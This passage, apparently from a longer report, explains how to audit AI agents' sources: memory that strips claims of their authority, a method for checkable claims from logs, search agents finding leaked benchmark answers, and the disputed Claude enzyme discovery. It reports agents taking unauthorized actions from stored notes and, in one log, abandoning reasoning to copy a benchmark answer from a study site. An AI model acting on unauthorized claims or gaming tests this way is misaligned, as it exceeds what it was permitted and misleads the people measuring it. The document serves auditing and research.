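Long-term memory creates a similar risk. An agent's memory software saves short notes from past conversations, a process called *consolidation*. Suppose a supplier claims in a letter that the notice period is 30 days. The software might save "The notice period for supplier 17 is 30 days" without mentioning the letter. A month later, the assistant can't distinguish this note from one based on the contract. Zhan and colleagues use the term *authority collapse* for cases where the software keeps a claim but loses the limits on its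 use that came from its source.

One study measured authority collapse using 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a third party's report. The study tested seven sets of memory instructions, most of them adapted from widely used products, with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, Mem0 classic with GPT-5.5, avoided it only by saving none of the 350 unauthorized claims.

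On average, the software upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorized claims, recording them as if the user had said or decided them. It saved another 8.2% with their limits intact and left out the remaining 74.0%, so about two thirds of the claims it saved lost their limits. In a separate experiment with basic memory instructions, requiring the software to save the claim raised the share of upgrades from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced it to 9.9%. A language model judged these results, and the researchers constructed the conversations, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

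In the next experiment, agents received the saved notes and a task. When the notes gave no sign of their source, agents in 50.3% of cases took an action that the source hadn't authorized. They took the corresponding authorized action in 49.4%, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The table shows the results for other kinds of notes.

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
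|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that mentions its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note with a separate, correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note with the most restrictive label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The cautious labels in the last row prevented about as many unauthorized actions as the correct ones, but the agents could complete hardly any authorized tasks because the labels marked too much.

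A company can generate correct labels automatically. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message behind each note, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about as many authorized tasks as before (40.0%, compared with 39.7%). The test used one combination of models, and the labels had only three levels, for claims from the user, the assistant or a tool. Such a label could stop the contract assistant from treating the supplier's claim as the company's own. To trace a later answer back to the letter, an auditor would also need the letter's identifier in the note.

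## What the records can prove about an answer's sources

Suppose the company ends the contract with 90 days' notice and the supplier sues. The company states that its assistant got the 90-day figure only from approved documents. Zhao proposes a method for checking such statements against records. The method was developed for agents' actions, such as sending emails, but an auditor can also apply it to what agents read.

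### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone examines the records:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle the claim and who writes each of them, provided the auditor can obtain them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In Zhao's invented email case, the company claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026, and states that each met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a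 batch.

The verdict depends on how much the records cover. Let E be all the actions in scope and K the ones that the records show, so that K ⊆ E. A claim that every action met the policy is

- *contradicted* if the records establish that an action in K violated the policy
- *supported* if there is evidence that K = E and every action in K met the policy
- *undecidable* in all other cases.

One exception is therefore enough to refute the claim about all of March, even if the records of other emails are missing. In Zhao's case, the agent emails a document to a press address after its chat interface records a confirmation from a user's account. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant for it. But the server's log must be complete for the period when somebody could have approved the grant, because the violation is the lack of a grant.

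To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March with a grant. She would also need evidence that no email could bypass the gateway, which signatures and hash chains can't provide.

One genuine record supports a claim that something happened at least once, such as "the agent read the contract", but only a complete set of records can contradict it.

The undecidable verdict can benefit a company that keeps poor records, since auditors can't use a lost log to contradict its claims. Zhao therefore wants auditors to name the missing record and report its loss as a separate finding. The method is still untested.

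### Five claims about the contract answer

The table applies the method to the assistant's answer about the notice period. The auditor has the company's access log, which records seven of the eight reads, and the document store's own log, which records all eight.

| Claim | Records needed | Verdict | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read the contract | Store's log | Supported | Whether the contract influenced the answer |
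| The agent read every source it cites | The answer and the store's log | Supported, but undecidable from the access log alone | Whether the model took the cited statements from those sources |
| The answer rests only on approved sources | Saved prompt, store's log, and the source's access lists at the time of each read | Contradicted, if the claim covers everything in the prompt | What the model learned in training |
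| The agent never opened the payroll file | Complete records from every place with a copy | Undecidable | Copies that nobody knows about |
| The answer was not looked up | Text of everything the agent received | Contradicted | Whether the model could have answered without looking |

To check that an agent read a contract, the auditor should rely on the data store's log entry, which the agent's software can't write. Zhao assumes that a company never invents log entries, which is reasonable for violations because a company has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself. But a company defending an answer would like to show that its agent read the contract, so it has a reason to invent an entry.

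**The agent read every source it cites.** Suppose the answer cites the contract, the expired draft and the document that is missing from the access log. Because the answer lists all its citations, the auditor can confirm this claim with three matching entries, even if the logs are incomplete. The access log has two of those entries and the store's log has all three. If neither log had an entry for a cited document, she could conclude that the agent hadn't read it only if the logs were complete or the document didn't exist.

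**The answer rests only on approved sources.** The verdict on this claim depends on how the company defines "approved" and "rests on":

| "Approved" means | "Rests on" means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| On the access lists in the search index | Text in the prompt | Supported, if the prompt contains nothing from elsewhere |
| On the source's access lists at the time of the read | Text in the prompt | Contradicted, because two pages of the price list entered the prompt |
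| On the source's access lists at the time of the read | Text that changed the answer | Undecidable from access records |

If the company could choose the definitions after seeing the records, it could get any of the three verdicts. In the third case, attribution tests could provide some evidence.

A company may want to prove that the agent never opened the payroll file. Suppose the one request that the policy layer refused was for this file. The decision record shows that the request failed, but it doesn't rule out another route, such as a shell command. The company can more easily support the narrower claim that the document store sent the agent no version of the file for this answer. To do so, it needs evidence that the store's log is complete and distinguishes the agent's reads from the employee's.

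An absent entry can still carry some weight. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the assistant read the file, and the log loses 1% of entries at random. If she finds no entry, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.1%.

But if somebody would have suppressed any entry for the payroll file, she would find nothing in either case, and the probability would stay at 10%. Zhao's rule allows for deliberate omissions, so a missing entry doesn't count as evidence merely because the log was unlikely to have lost it.

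The claim that **the answer was not looked up** fails here because the documents the assistant received included the amendment, which gives the period of 90 days. People make this claim when they want to credit a system with reasoning or discovery, but a document assistant is supposed to look things up.

### Knowledge from outside the session

Even if the company could prove that the assistant never opened a file, the file's contents could have reached the model another way. An earlier session may have left a summary in memory, or the employee may have pasted a paragraph into her question. The company can check its older logs and the saved prompt for these. It has no access record for the model's training, which another company carried out before the assistant existed. If the supplier had once attached the contract to a public court filing, the model could have learned the notice period from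 the filing.

The auditor can ask the model the question again without any tools or notes. If it repeatedly gives the correct period, it may have learned the period in training, or it may be guessing a common one. Either way, she doesn't learn whether the original answer came from memory. If it fails, she has only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, because a different wording might still produce it.

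The number of searches in a log can also suggest whether an agent found its answer or already remembered it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports results from BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web. Agents using Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.1 solved many of its questions after very few searches, which suggests that they were checking answers they remembered. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test, the quick solutions disappeared and the agents searched for far more rounds. For a single answer, however, a short search may only mean that the question was easy.

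### Test answers that agents found online

A *benchmark* is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are on the web, so an agent with a search tool may find the answers while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem *search-time contamination* in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025).

Researchers tested search agents on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The researchers then blocked the site, which works like the removal test for documents, and accuracy on those questions fell. The drop was about 15% for Perplexity's agents, according to Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*.

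Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined more kinds of leak on six medical benchmarks. Their main subject was Tongyi Deep Research, because its logs show every search phrase, page visit, intermediate summary and reasoning step. They searched these logs in three stages:

1. They compared the web addresses in the search results with patterns for data-sharing sites, exam-preparation sites and the benchmarks' own names. A match shows only that the agent's search led to material connected with the test.
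2. For each page that the agent opened, they measured how much of the question appeared on it:

   overlap = length of the longest shared piece of text / length of the question.

3. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether the page gave direct evidence for the correct answer.

People checked the third stage on two of the benchmarks. On Medbullets, it found 83.3% of the real leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, 94.85% of the leaks it reported were real.

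The table shows how often the agent opened a page with the answer, and how accurate its current answer was just before and after.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy before the leak | Accuracy after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| MMLU, medical questions | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 0% | 80.0% |
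| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| HLE, medical questions | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 20.0% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Part of the increase arises because Wang and colleagues counted every step without an answer as wrong, even though the agent may have been about to answer correctly anyway. But in one example, the log shows the agent finding the answer on Chegg, a study-help site, and dropping its own reasoning in favor of that answer.

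Leaked answers raised the total score less than the table might suggest. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. Without the 507 questions with a leaked answer, the score with search is still about 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from other information, or from leaks that the detector missed. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. The three HLE questions with detected answer pages can account for at most 2 percentage points.

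A benchmark's address in a log doesn't show that the agent benefited. On four of the six benchmarks, the agent did better on questions whose search results contained such addresses than on the other questions, but on MedQA and MedMCQA it did worse. An auditor needs the text of the pages to find out whether they contained the answer.

Commercial agents reveal less. Wang and colleagues could see only their answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses, so they compared the visited pages with the questions and then checked by hand whether the answers were there. They did this for the first 100 MedQA questions:

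| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not available |

These records show that Gemini opened the answer pages, which contradicts the claim that it never looked up an answer. But they don't prove that it needed those pages. Without search, it got only three of the 100 questions wrong, so it could answer at least 57 of the 60 leaked questions on its own. Its 97 correct answers without search don't prove that it reasoned them out, because a benchmark that is widely copied online may also be in its training data.

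Valyu's zero seems to reflect where it searched. It appears to use selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the open web. On PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

Researchers can also measure, without running an agent, how many answers are available online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and searched the web for the beginning of each. The correct answer appeared in the search results for 25.3% of them. A stricter test, which also required more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences to appear, flagged 13.8%. These figures describe what an agent could find, but only a log of its searches can show whether it found it.

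A researcher who claims that an agent looked up none of the answers needs a complete record of its searches and the text of every page as the agent received it. A page's address is a poor substitute for the text because pages appear, change and disappear (Chen, 2026). The researcher also needs a reliable way to detect leaked answers. If six answers had leaked, a detector with an 83.3% chance of finding each one would miss at least one about two thirds of the time.

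Limiting what an agent can reach is easier than proving that an agent on the open web never came across an answer. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and using private or newly generated questions. The researcher can then search the collection for answers before the test. This makes a claim about search much easier to support, but a closed collection doesn't rule out answers the model memorized in training.

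### The enzyme dispute

A similar question arose about a scientific finding in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, the company's model, had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The system Claude found, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a row of repeated DNA sequences.

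According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed repeats beside one of the genes. Anthropic's scientists then ran experiments, but the system's function was still unknown, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

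Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed Anthropic's account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. In The Insider's Russian-language *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

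Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. "I cannot demonstrate that," he told CNN in an article that Scripps News published as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He says information about his work may have reached the model through training, but he considers it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

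Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed to have discovered only the wider system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work.

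The claim "Claude found this independently" is too vague to check, so the table lists four ways Mestre's work, or the data behind it, could have influenced the result.

| Possible route | Records needed | What the records could show |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opened his drafts during the search | Tool calls of all 950 agents, and the read log of the system that stores users' conversations | One entry would prove it; ruling it out requires complete logs |
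| Staff knew of his work and guided the search | The same read log for staff accounts, and every instruction to the agents | Whether staff opened the drafts, and how specific the instructions were |
| The model learned from his drafts in training | The training data and the records of how Anthropic selected it | Whether the drafts, or text derived from them, were included |
| Both groups found the pattern in the same data | The agents' record of the datasets and analyses they used | Whether the agents had a route to the result that didn't involve his drafts |

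The agents' access records are directly relevant to the first and last routes. According to The Insider, Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude reportedly found by itself. Logs showing each step the agents took from that data to the repeats would make an independent discovery more believable. They couldn't rule out training as a source, because a model that had learned about the pattern might have been more likely to look for it.

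The instructions given to Claude bear on Mestre's second explanation. Scripps News reports that the scientists asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. If the full instructions are no more specific, they would support Anthropic's description of Claude's role during the search, but they wouldn't show how much human expertise went into setting up the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

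Anthropic's statement about its biology team concerns permissions. Zhao distinguishes what a configuration allows from what a system did, and only a record of events can show what the system did. The company's access settings could show that the team wasn't allowed to read users' conversations. To show that nobody on the team read them, Anthropic would need the read log of the system that stores the conversations, along with evidence that the log is complete.

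Checking the statement about training requires different records. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* describes 2025 terms that let users of the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic could train future models on their conversations, and that excluded business services. These terms don't contradict Anthropic's statement, because permission to use data doesn't show that the company used it. Mestre's account type and settings would show whether his conversations were eligible. If they were, an auditor would have to search the training data for his drafts, and she could miss a paraphrase.

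If Mestre kept copies of his conversations, they would be an independent record. If Anthropic's own records confirmed the dates, the copies would prove that his findings were in Anthropic's systems before the announcement, but not that anything left the conversation store. The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether his drafts contributed to the discovery.

Finding the drafts in the training data would show that the model had been exposed to them, but not that they led to the discovery. To test whether they did, Anthropic would have to train the model again without the drafts and repeat the search, probably several times, since the agents might find the pattern in one run and miss it in another.
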